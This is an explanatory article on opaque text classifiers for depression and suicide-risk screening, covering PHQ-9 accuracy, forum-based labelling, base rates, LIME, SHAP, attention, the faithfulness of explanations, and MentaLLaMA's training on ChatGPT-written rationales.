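# Opaque models in mental health screening, and whether generated explanations can replace transparency

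## Screening from text, and what counts as an explanation

Mental health screening sorts many people into those who may have a condition, such as depression, and those who probably do not, before anyone makes a diagnosis. Screening from text does this with software that processes what people have written. *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* (Kandeel, Abo Hamza and colleagues, 2026) lists social media posts, clinical records and online discussions as the material. The software is typically a classifier, which takes in a text and returns only a label, such as "depression: yes", or a score that the developer turns into a label by setting a threshold.

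The classifier uses millions of learned numbers to turn text into a label, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it flagged one person and not another, even with access to the code. Such a model is called opaque, or a black box. A model is transparent if people can find out how it reached a result and check it. Large language models (LLMs), which write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, can return a label and then give reasons for it in plain English, but giving fluent reasons is not obviously the same as being transparent. How much the difference matters depends on what a flag is and who has to act on it.

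### Screening is not diagnosis

Doctors usually screen with a questionnaire. For depression, the most common one in general practice is the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9). Its nine items match the nine symptoms in the standard psychiatric definition of major depression. One item, for example, is "feeling down, depressed or hopeless". The person rates how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so the total runs from 0 to 27. *Associations Between Personality Functioning, Childhood Trauma and Non-adherence in Cardiovascular Disease*, which used the questionnaire with cardiovascular patients, gives the usual bands: 5 to 9 is mild, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe, and 20 or above severe.

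A total of 10 or more commonly counts as a positive screen, but not as a diagnosis. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) points out that a questionnaire cannot distinguish symptoms of major depression from the same symptoms with another medical or psychological cause. Somebody has to assess the person. In research, the reference standard is a semistructured interview, in which a trained clinician uses judgment and rules out other explanations.

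*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) checked the questionnaire against such interviews, using data from 100 studies and 44,503 participants overall. At a cut-off of 10, its sensitivity (the share of depressed people it flags) and specificity (the share of people without depression it does not flag) were both 85%. Choosing a lower cut-off catches more depressed people but wrongly flags more people without depression. At 5, sensitivity is 98% and specificity 53%; at 15, they are 52% and 96%. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports that, in the same body of studies, the best cut-off for a single study ranged from 3 to 18.

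National health bodies disagree on whether doctors should screen for depression at all. Negeri and colleagues note that the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends it, while the Canadian task force and the UK National Screening Committee do not.

The PHQ-9 makes errors, but it is transparent. Its score is the sum of the patient's answers, so anyone can see where each point came from. Suppose a patient with a newborn at home scores 12, and every point came from sleep, tiredness, appetite and concentration. The doctor can see that the score may be misleading, because caring for a newborn could cause the same problems, and knows what to ask next.

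### Where a text classifier's labels come from

Unlike a nine-question screening questionnaire, a text classifier learns from labeled examples, so what it learns to detect depends on who or what supplied the labels. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026) describes clinicians who label posts by hand, datasets that rely on users' own statements about their condition, and a hybrid in which researchers expand a small set of expert labels step by step.

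Labelling users by their own statements makes it possible to build very large datasets. *MindSET* (Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 13 million Reddit posts by searching for people who reported a diagnosis. Users qualified if they wrote "I was officially diagnosed with depression by my doctor", but not if they wrote "I think I might have depression". The paper cites an accuracy of 96.4% for the search pattern in picking out genuine statements of a diagnosis. Nobody checked the diagnoses themselves, and Mankarious and colleagues say they treat the statements as correct labels because they have no clinical ground truth.

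Labelling posts by the forum where they appeared takes even less work. The largest dataset in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026) has 144,000 posts. Its positive examples came from forums such as r/depression and r/bipolar, and its negative ones from forums such as r/politics, r/bicycletouring and r/sports. The researchers also looked for self-disclosure and removed people who posted in both kinds of forum. Two annotators then checked a sample of 1,000 posts and agreed almost perfectly. But they were told to mark whether a post mentioned mental illness, emotional disturbance or a diagnosis, so their agreement shows that people can tell what a post is about, but gives little evidence of whether the writer was ill.

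The best F1 score on this dataset was 99.5% on posts from the same forums and 96% on posts from forums that the model had not seen. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity). Writing about a sister dataset with similar control forums, Hasan and Saquer argue that mixing the controls makes a classifier learn the language of mental illness instead of the topics of the forums. That is hard to accept in full, because posts about panic attacks and posts about bicycle tours differ in subject whatever state their writers are in. Links could also help a classifier tell the groups apart, since 26% of the control posts contained one, against 3% of the mental health posts. The test on unseen forums doesn't rule out these problems, because its controls came from r/travel and r/geopolitics, and a model that had only learned to spot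 talk about mental health would pass it.

Mankarious and colleagues removed posts from mental health forums so that the task would not be trivial. Their F1 scores for depression were 76% with one method and 86% with another. The two collections differ in too many ways for the gap between their scores to measure how much the topic helps, though it very likely helps a lot.

### What a flag is worth

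Suppose a health service screens 1,000 people, of whom 70 are depressed. This 7% rate is realistic, since Negeri and colleagues found it among people without a current diagnosis or treatment in two of their three groups of studies, though the rate in the third was 16%. The example also assumes that the model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 85%. These figures come from the questionnaire and have not been shown here for any text classifier.

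The model flags 85% of the 70 depressed people, which is about 60, and misses the other 10 or so. It also flags 15% of the 930 people who are not depressed, which is about 140. So there are 200 flags, and 30% of them are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

The result of this formula depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people who have the condition. Negeri and colleagues calculate that, with the questionnaire's accuracy held fixed, 23% of flags are correct when 5% of people are depressed, and 65% are correct when 25% of people are depressed.

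Even a better model would flag many people wrongly. A model with 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity would have an F1 score of 93% on a test set with equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people. Among the 1,000 people, it would flag 65 correctly and 65 wrongly, and its F1 score would fall to 65% even though the model had not changed.

Someone has to go through the flags and decide whom to call and in what order. A bare classifier gives that person 200 identical labels, while a language model adds an explanation to each, and the explanations are what they will read. Nobody will read anything about the 10 depressed people the model missed unless the service also collects explanations for negative labels and pays someone to read them.

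### Three things called opacity

Complaints about black boxes conflate several problems. *How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, separates three of them: deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical training, and opacity that comes from the nature and scale of machine learning.

A model is opaque through secrecy when a company won't show outsiders the model or its training data. A generated explanation does little to fix this, because the company still controls the model that writes the explanation and the reader still can't inspect anything. The remedy is for the company to disclose the model and data, or to give an auditor access to them.

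Lack of training is a different obstacle, and plain language could help a great deal with it. A nurse probably couldn't read the complete code of a screening system, but a plain explanation could help her just as a one-page guide to PHQ-9 scoring would. Someone who understands the scoring has to write that guide, though, and no one understands a large neural model well enough to do the same, because its computation is too complex for even its own engineers to follow. An explanation could help with that complexity only if it accurately reported what the computation did. Otherwise the nurse would have something easy to read but would know no more about the model than before.

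Researchers have tried two main ways around the complexity. One is to apply attribution tools to classifiers such as MentalBERT, which gives each word a number that estimates how much it contributed to the label. The other is to train language models, such as MentaLLaMA and MentalGLM, to give written reasons for their labels.

### Plausible, consistent, faithful

Here is an invented post, with the forum's name left in the text by a careless developer:

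> r/depression. Third week of this. I go to work, I come home, I eat something. I can't see any of it getting better.

The model returns "depression: yes" and adds: "The writer expresses hopelessness about the future, a common symptom of depression."

The explanation is plausible, meaning it looks convincing or clinically sensible to a reader. Hopelessness is in the PHQ-9, and the last sentence of the post does sound hopeless. The explanation is also consistent, meaning it supports the label it comes with, whatever produced that label. If the model had written "the writer describes an ordinary busy stretch at work" next to the same "yes", any attentive reader would have noticed the mismatch without knowing anything about the model.

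Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what determined the label. Testing it requires an experiment, because rereading the explanation can't reveal it. Suppose we delete the last sentence of the post and the label stays "yes". We then restore the sentence and change only "r/depression" to "r/bicycletouring", and the label flips to "no". (A version of the input with one fact changed is called a counterfactual.) In this example, the forum's name determined the label and the hopelessness had no effect, so the explanation is plausible and consistent but unfaithful. A model could end up this way if its training labels came from the forums, because it would only need to learn the forum's name.

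A faithful explanation would have been "this post comes from r/depression". A clinician would consider that a poor reason, but it would be very useful to the developer because it would show that the model was relying on the source of the post.

The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is standard in interpretability research, and the usual reference is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who need an explanation don't know how the model works and can only report how convincing they find it. Comparing an explanation with the correct answer doesn't help either, because a faithful account of a wrong prediction should describe the faulty process behind it. They also think all-or-nothing faithfulness is probably out of reach, and call for judging it by degree. That seems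 right for screening, where the forum's name and the hopeless sentence might easily both contribute to a prediction.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* that a model can give a correct medical answer with spurious reasoning or a wrong one with a persuasive rationale. They tested models on medical exam questions. Like theirs, most direct tests of faithfulness don't involve mental health screening, so the results apply to screening only by analogy.

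Jacovi and Goldberg also offer a thought experiment against dismissing unfaithful explanations outright, since they can still be useful. In it, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and they would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers.

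The same holds for the invented post. The writer did sound hopeless, and a worker with 200 flags to sort might be right to call that person first, whatever caused the model to flag the post. But the model would also flag a man who asks on r/depression how to support his brother, and it would miss a woman who writes the same hopeless lines on a cycling forum. A supervisor who had read fifty of these explanations would conclude that the model detects hopelessness, and might then use it on patients' messages to a clinic, which have no forum name. Jacovi and Goldberg, using the example of a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending, suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

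So there may be no single answer to whether generated explanations can replace transparency. The worker wants to know whom to call, the supervisor wants to know what the model responds to, and the man with the brother, if he ever learns of the flag, wants to contest it. For which of these purposes, if any, can a generated explanation replace transparency?

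## MentalBERT and the tools that explain classifiers afterwards

MentalBERT is a typical example of an opaque text classifier. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built it from BERT, a general-purpose Google language model that had been trained on books and Wikipedia to predict hidden words. They continued this training on 13.7 million sentences from seven Reddit forums, including r/depression, r/SuicideWatch and r/offmychest. This stage, called pre-training, needs no labels because the hidden word is the right answer. After it, the model can predict hidden words in posts from those forums, but it has no output for depression.

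That output comes from fine-tuning. The developers attach a small classifier to the model and train both on labeled posts for one task, such as detecting depression or stress. Ji and colleagues also built MentalRoBERTa from RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT.

The extra pre-training helped MentalBERT on only one of three depression datasets, where its F1 score was 94.6% against plain BERT's 90.9%. The two models scored about the same on another, and MentalBERT scored lower on the third (86.2% against 88.5%). MentalRoBERTa had the highest score of all the models on two of the three. Ji and colleagues released both MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa for non-clinical use and warn that the predictions "are not psychiatric diagnoses".

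### From a post to a probability

The invented post begins with "r/depression" and ends with "I can't see any of it getting better." The software splits it into 33 tokens, counting punctuation, and adds a marker at each end. It then looks up a list of 768 numbers for each of the 35 tokens.

These lists pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. For every token, a head calculates 35 weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix information from the whole post into that token's list. The list for "better" might take in a lot from "can't". After more arithmetic, the result goes to the next layer. With 144 heads and 35 × 35 weights in each, this short post produces about 176,000 attention weights.

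After the last layer, the classifier keeps only the 768 numbers for the start marker, which now carry information from the whole post. It turns them into a probability, say 0.91. If the threshold is 0.5, the output is "depression: yes".

Anyone with a copy of the model can print every number in this calculation. But if a clinician finds that the 412th number for "better" in the seventh layer is 1.83, she can't ask the patient about it, as she could about an item on the PHQ-9. Fine-tuning adjusted the model's 110 million parameters so that the final label would be right, without requiring any intermediate number to stand for hopelessness, tiredness or any other concept we have a name for. Some of these numbers may do so anyway, but finding out would take a research project.

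### The case for requiring reasons

Papers that call opacity a problem for psychology and psychiatry often cite Sheu's 2020 review, *Illuminating the Black Box*. Sheu points out that deep neural networks can predict accurately from peripheral features or noise that correlate with the label but are otherwise unrelated to the disorder. A depression classifier might therefore do well on its developers' data but be less reliable in the real world. If clinicians could see what the model relied on, they could use their expertise to judge whether to trust it in a given setting.

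The best-known demonstration of such a shortcut is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. The classifier relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test messages had the same headers, so the problem could not be seen in the accuracy figure. A depression classifier trained on forum posts could go wrong in the same way.

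Opacity also makes a flag hard to contest. The man who asked on r/depression how to support his brother can tell a reviewer that he isn't the one who is ill, and the reviewer can overrule the label. But neither can identify the mistake in the classifier or say whether it will flag his next post. Sheu writes that both the clinician and the patient would want to know why a suicide-risk model put the patient in a high-risk group.

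A clinician also can't weigh a bare label against what she already knows. Suppose a patient has told her that he feels hopeless, and a classifier then flags his messages. The flag adds almost nothing if the classifier was responding to the same hopelessness, but it is new evidence if the classifier picked up something else. With only "depression: yes", she can't tell which, and may count the same evidence twice.

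Sheu also argues that interpretation can help science by pointing to mechanisms and that the EU's data protection law explicitly requires it, though these arguments are less central to screening. The legal claim is disputed. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) found that some authors treat an explanation as a legal obligation and others as a suggested best practice.

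### Is accuracy enough?

The commentary *Deep learning in obsessive-compulsive disorder* predicts that clinicians are unlikely to base a high-stakes treatment decision on an output whose rationale they don't understand. Yet doctors prescribe acetaminophen and many antidepressants without fully knowing how they work. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus, nor any movement towards one. London, the most influential opponent of requiring explainability in their review, argues that opaque decisions are routine in medicine and that rigorous testing is often more reliable than theories about why something works. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain would harm patients.

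If a classifier had been checked against clinical interviews as thoroughly as the PHQ-9 has, doctors could reasonably use it to decide whom to interview, even if nobody could explain why it flagged someone.

Critics in the same review reply that trial results for drugs carry over to new settings much better than those for machine learning models. Their example is a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that beat expert ophthalmologists during training but failed on many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a problem with the model and its training data, and that openness about how the model was developed would reveal it without explaining individual outputs. A doctor could compare her patient with the people in the training data, just as she would with the participants in a drug trial. They add that a wrong result can come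 with an explanation that looks rational.

This answer is sound in general but hard to apply to screening from text. Ji and colleagues deliberately collected no user profiles for the pre-training posts. That was good for privacy, but a doctor with a 70-year-old patient can't look up how many 70-year-olds wrote them. Drug trials also usually measure something that matters to patients, while a high F1 score on forum-labeled posts may not reflect anything that does.

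Language also varies between groups and changes over time. Kandeel and colleagues cite a study in which BERT-based models trained on English lost 15% of their accuracy on Mandarin or Spanish posts. Only 7 of the 35 mental health AI studies in their review had audited their systems for bias.

Blackman and Veerapen also complain that many arguments for explainability confuse using an opaque model with automating decisions. They discourage automating decisions with opaque models, but think the case for explainability is weaker when a clinician decides. In screening, a clinician decides only about the people the classifier flags, so for the depressed people it misses, the decision is in effect automated.

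So accuracy could be enough for the worker who decides whom to call, if the service has tested the classifier against interviews with its own patients and repeats the test when the patients or their language change. No explanation can replace that test, though one that exposed a shortcut could show the supervisor where the classifier would fail. The accuracy argument doesn't help the man with the brother much, because a figure for thousands of people can't explain what went wrong in his case.

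### LIME: deleting words and fitting a line

Several tools are designed to explain the outputs of an already trained classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced one of the most popular, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). It works with any classifier because it needs only the inputs and outputs.

To explain the flag on the invented post, LIME makes perhaps 5,000 copies of it, each with a random selection of words missing, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then looks for a simple formula that predicts the classifier's scores from which words are present. The formula has the form

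score ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ,

where each z is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is missing, and each w is that word's attribution. LIME picks the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible, and it gives more importance to copies that are close to the original post. It also limits the number of words in the formula, to keep the explanation short enough to read.

If the flag depended mainly on the forum's name, the copies without "depression" would get much lower scores, and the word would receive a large weight. The developer would quickly spot the problem. This is how Ribeiro and colleagues discovered that a classifier was relying on the headers in the newsgroup data.

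However, LIME's explanation depends on the copies. Sheu notes that the choice of what counts as nearby is arbitrary and that some copies may be unlike anything in the real world. One copy of our post might read "r. Week of. I to work, come, I", which nobody would write, and the classifier's score for it may have little to do with how it handles ordinary posts. Sheu also warns that two very similar inputs to a complex model can get quite different attributions.

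### SHAP: sharing out the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHapley Additive exPlanations (SHAP), which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the words are the players and the classifier's score is the payout. The attribution of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ].

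S is a set of words that doesn't include word i, |S| is the number of words in it, n is the total number of words, and f(S) is the classifier's score when only the words in S are present. The first bracket is the weight given to each set, and the second is how much the score changes when word i is added to it. The sum runs over every possible set. φᵢ is therefore the average change in the score when word i is added, over all the orders in which the words could be added.

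This example uses the sentence "I'm not happy" and two invented classifiers, A and B. To keep the arithmetic short, "I'm" always stays in, leaving only two players, "not" and "happy".

| Words present | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| I'm | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| I'm not | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| I'm happy | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| I'm not happy | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With classifier A, adding "not" first raises the score by 0.10 (from 0.30 to 0.40), and adding it after "happy" raises the score by 0.70 (from 0.10 to 0.80). Its attribution is the average, 0.40. Adding "happy" first lowers the score by 0.20, and adding it second raises the score by 0.40, so its attribution is 0.10. The two attributions and the starting score of 0.30 add up to 0.80, the score for the whole sentence.

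Lundberg and Lee call this adding up "local accuracy". They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with local accuracy and two other properties. One is that a missing word gets zero. The other is that a word's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three properties.

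Despite the proof, the exact values are impractical to calculate. Our 33-token post has about 8.6 billion possible sets of tokens, so SHAP has to estimate the values from a sample. Common versions also assume that the features are independent, which is clearly false of words in a sentence.

Even exact values can be the same for two classifiers that behave differently. For classifier B, "not" raises the score by 0.40 and "happy" by 0.10 in either order, so B's attributions for "I'm not happy" are identical to A's. But A gives "I'm happy" a score of 0.10, because it treats "happy" as a good sign unless "not" reverses it. B gives "I'm happy" 0.40, because it counts both words as signs of depression wherever they occur. A supervisor would want to get rid of B, but she couldn't tell it from A by the attributions for "I'm not happy".

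Attributions give each word a score, but they don't show how the model combined the words. Shapley values can be extended to pairs, which would separate A from B. But a 33-token post has 528 pairs and even more groups of three, so the explanation would soon be as hard to read as the model.

### Attention weights as an explanation

LIME and SHAP explain a model's predictions without looking inside it. Highlighting the words with the largest attention weights inside the model takes less computation. MentalBERT has 144 attention heads, so this approach requires choosing how to combine their weights. One method, attention rollout, which appears in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), merges the weights from all layers into one score per token, based on attention from the start marker.

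Researchers have long disagreed about whether the highlights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace shuffled a model's attention weights and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that still gave practically the same prediction. They reasoned that if very different highlights can accompany the same prediction, the original highlights can hardly be called the explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the original weights are not arbitrary, because the model learned them together with all its other parts, and replacing them by hand breaks that link. They also held that attention provides an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

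Both points seem right to me, but the reply helps a clinician little. If several sets of highlights would do equally well, she still has to ask which words would change the label if altered. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, cites several studies that found that standard attention methods cannot give true explanations of a model's decisions.

Attention is more informative when researchers intervene on it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts to the label. They found that some attention heads focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching off those heads reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut. The same approach might show how a depression classifier uses the name of a forum, but it requires full access to the model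 and a suspicion about what to look for.

### Do the highlights match what experts would highlight?

*WellDunn* (Mohammadi, Raff and colleagues, 2024) tested attention on two collections of posts from r/Depression and r/SuicideWatch. Annotators had labeled the posts by the areas of wellness affected, such as physical, social or emotional, so the task is related to depression screening but not identical to it. The first collection, MultiWD, has 3,281 posts and allows several labels per post. The second, WellXplain, has 3,092 posts with one of four labels each, and its expert annotators also marked the words that justified the label.

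For each WellXplain post, the researchers took the four tokens with the highest attention scores and checked whether they overlapped by at least 50% with the experts' explanation. The attention-overlap score is the share of posts that met this threshold.

| Model, ordinary training | Attention overlap | Agreement with correct labels (MCC) |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| BERT | 0.21 | 0.79 |
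| PsychBERT | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| MentalBERT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| XLNet | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa | 0.00 | 0.80 |

MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for guessing. The models performed about equally well on the task, and their overlap scores were unrelated to their performance. MentalBERT was trained on mental health forums, but its attention was no closer to the experts' than BERT's was. A training method that lets a model abstain when it is unsure raised the average overlap from 0.14 to 0.19, and the best score to 0.28. LLaMA and MedAlpaca, two larger language models, scored zero.

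Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the models may be "right for the wrong reasons". They may be, but the scores are hard to interpret without a chance baseline. WellXplain posts average 112 words and the experts' explanations about 25. At least two of four words picked at random from such a post would fall within the explanation about a fifth of the time. So MentalBERT's attention did no better than random picks, and RoBERTa's did much worse. Because RoBERTa scored exactly zero, I suspect that either its top tokens were systematically ones no expert would mark, such as punctuation, or something went wrong in matching tokens to words.

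A more basic problem is that the test measures plausibility, since it compares attention with experts' reasons. A low score could mean that the model used the wrong words, or that it used the right ones and the attention weights don't reflect this. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge the debate about attention and reply that the earlier studies had no expert explanations to compare with. But expert explanations can't show what determined the model's label, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave.

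Developers could also train a model on the passages experts marked. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) tested this on cancer reports. Adding the marked passages to the training data gave the highest overlap between the model's attention and those passages, but for single words, adding more labeled reports did about as well.

### Recent depression and suicide-risk models

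Attribution tools are now common in this field. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) applies SHAP to a model that sorts chats from a German crisis line for young people into no suicidality, suicidal thoughts, and more advanced planning or action. Three trained raters assessed 1,348 chats with a standard suicide-risk scale, which makes the labels much better than forum names. The model classified 79% of the test chats correctly, compared with 61% for an older type of model. SHAP linked suicidality to self-reference, negation, low self-esteem and absolutist language.

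The list makes clinical sense, but scoring single words is of limited use when a sentence contains a negation. "I don't want to die" and "I don't want to live" both contain "don't", so a counselor needs to know how the model used the rest of the sentence.

Other studies draw stronger conclusions than their results support. *Explainable Text-Based Depression and Suicide Risk Prediction from Social Media* found that "die", sadness and negative sentiment had the most influence on its model, and concluded that the model's decisions align with psychologically relevant indicators. But the researchers had given the model ready-made scores for categories such as death and sadness, so it isn't surprising that SHAP attributed some of the model's output to them. *Explainable Predictive Model for Suicidal Ideation During COVID-19* says it used LIME and SHAP to find the keywords that "trigger suicidal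 ideation". At most, the tools found words that raise a classifier's score, which doesn't show what triggers suicidal thoughts in people.

*AttentionDep* (2025) highlights words and word pairs to explain ratings of depression severity. In posts with the lowest rating, words such as "stereotype" and "disgustingly" still received attention. In severe posts, the phrase "diagnosed anxiety" did. Using that phrase may well help the model's accuracy, but a screening service mostly looks for people who don't have a diagnosis yet.

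Sometimes the attributions don't even identify words. A study of suicide risk in US veterans, *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, averaged the numbers for all the words in a clinical note before passing them to a second model. SHAP could only show which positions in the averaged list mattered, like the 412th number in our example. To link those positions to words, the researchers had to compare each word's numbers there with the average for the note.

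Another way to check the tools is to see whether they agree with each other. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared the top words from five methods on a single model. SHAP and LIME were one of the most similar pairs, yet their average overlap was only 0.31, where 1 would mean identical lists. For two lists of ten words, that is about five words in common. The texts were medical abstracts, so the figure may differ for posts about mental health. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) studied depression using brain recordings instead of text, and also found that the results depended substantially on the method.

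The tools can still be informative when they disagree. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) deleted the words that each tool ranked highest and measured how far the model's probability fell. LIME and two versions of SHAP did better than random rankings and better than rankings made by deleting one word at a time. The tasks were reasoning about sentences and emergency triage, not mental health screening, and the test somewhat favors tools that themselves work by deleting words. Still, the result is evidence that these attributions partly reflect what the model responds to, which no one has shown for the attention weights in WellXplain.

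A list of words and scores may be enough for a developer looking for shortcuts in the classifier, but it is less useful to the worker with 200 flags. *From Explainability to Action* (2025) argues that a SHAP plot or a list of LIME keywords is raw data that an expert still has to interpret. Kandala and Moharir (2026) write in *How Human-AI Collaboration Illuminates Mental Health Care* that both tools often lack clinical relevance.

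Clinicians seem to agree. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), a survey about predictions outside mental health, 21 participants said attention highlights had little relevance to the outcome, while 12 favored LIME's display. Written rationales got the most positive feedback, with 16 participants finding them intuitive and 15 finding them accurate. But these ratings measure how plausible participants found the explanations, not how faithfully the explanations reflect the model's computation.

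## MentaLLaMA and MentalGLM, models trained to give reasons

MentaLLaMA and MentalGLM, two language models trained to explain their own labels, grew out of a study of ChatGPT. In *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT label social media posts for depression or stress and give its reasons. They concluded that its explanations "approach human performance" and that it could make mental health analysis more transparent. Building on that conclusion, the developers of MentaLLaMA and MentalGLM used explanations from ChatGPT and the later GPT-4 to train smaller models that anyone can download.

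### How good were ChatGPT's explanations?

The prompt for ChatGPT (an early 2023 version) contained a post and a question, such as whether the writer was likely to suffer from "very severe" depression. ChatGPT had to consider the emotions in the post, answer yes or no, and then explain its reasoning step by step. Three annotators scored each explanation from 0 to 3 on fluency, reliability (how trustworthy the support for the label was), completeness and overall quality. A PhD student in quantitative psychology then checked the scores.

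For 121 posts that ChatGPT had labeled correctly, the average was close to 3 for fluency, above 2.7 for reliability, and above 2.5 for completeness and overall quality. InstructGPT-3, an older and smaller model, averaged below 1 for fluency on the same posts.

The annotators gave ChatGPT's explanations high scores, but the phrase "human performance" comes from the scale, on which the researchers had defined a 3 as approaching human performance. The annotators scored no explanations written by people, so their scores don't show how ChatGPT's explanations compare with a psychologist's.

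The explanations were much less reliable when ChatGPT's label was wrong. For 42 such posts, more than half of the explanations scored below 1 for reliability, though they were still about as fluent. In the earlier screening example, 140 of the 200 flags were wrong, so the worker would mostly be reading the kind of explanation that scored badly. She might notice that a reason is weak and rightly move that person down her list. But she doesn't know which labels are wrong, and she can't tell from how fluent the explanation is.

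ChatGPT's labels also depended on how the question was worded. On a set of posts about stress, its F1 score was 72% when the prompt asked about "very severe" stress, 53% for "any" stress and 51% for "some" stress. The change in wording must have changed the labels of many posts, and an explanation that discusses only the writer's emotions leaves out that influence. When the researchers added examples written by experts to the prompt, the scores still ranged from 62% to 75%.

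### The MentaLLaMA recipe

ChatGPT was also less accurate than the classifiers it might replace. Its F1 score on the Depression_Reddit dataset was 82.4%, against 94.6% for MentalBERT. In *MentaLLaMA*, a paper with the same lead author, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried to improve both the labels and the explanations by fine-tuning an open language model. This required posts with a label and a detailed written explanation. No open collection of such posts existed, partly because expert-written explanations are expensive.

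So the researchers had ChatGPT write most of them. They took 10 existing datasets of labeled posts and text messages. The tasks included detecting depression, stress or loneliness, telling disorders apart, and identifying the cause of someone's stress. Experts wrote 35 sample explanations for each dataset, 350 in all. For every post, the researchers then gave ChatGPT an instruction, the post, its label from the dataset, and two of the experts' explanations for each possible label. The prompt ended with the post's label and the word "Reasoning:", and ChatGPT had to continue from there. Every sample therefore has the form

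[label] Reasoning: [explanation]

In one text message, for instance, the writer complained of being too tired to wake up. The dataset labeled the cause of stress as "health issues", and ChatGPT had to explain that label.

The finished collection, the Interpretable Mental Health Instruction (IMHI) dataset, has about 105,000 samples, including 72,000 for training. There are more samples than source posts and messages, which number about 86,000, because the researchers asked several questions about some of them. More than half of the samples come from a single Reddit dataset, SWMH, which was labeled by weak supervision, meaning that the labels come from a cheap, indirect signal instead of human annotators. The basic screening question of whether the writer suffers from depression appears in fewer than 2,800 samples.

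Yang and colleagues used the training samples to fine-tune three versions of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. The training adjusts the model's parameters to make this sum as large as possible over all the samples:

Σ log P(rⱼ | q, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

Here q is the post together with the question, and rⱼ is the j-th token of the desired response. P is the probability the model gives this token, based on q and the earlier tokens of the response. The model thus learns to answer each post with the dataset's label, then ChatGPT's explanation of that label.

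### Reasons for a label that was already there

Suppose the invented post from r/depression were in the collection with the label "yes". ChatGPT would probably write that the author feels hopeless about the future. If the label were "no", it could write that the author still goes to work and eats, and mentions no guilt or thoughts of death. Both explanations are plausible, but we couldn't learn from either one where the label came from, because the prompt doesn't include what an annotator was thinking or which forum supplied the label.

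Sometimes ChatGPT's response contradicted the label. One tweet in the T-SID dataset shared an answer to a question about how soon a person can take a pregnancy test, but it was labeled as post-traumatic stress disorder. ChatGPT responded that the label was wrong and that the tweet showed no sign of any disorder. Experts checked cases like this and corrected the label or the explanation.

Yang and colleagues report that ChatGPT agreed with the supplied label more than 90% of the time on 7 of the 10 datasets. The rate was below 80% for the datasets on loneliness and interpersonal risk factors, and below 70% for T-SID, another weakly supervised dataset. If these rates hold for all samples, the experts had at least 3,500 samples to check from these three datasets alone.

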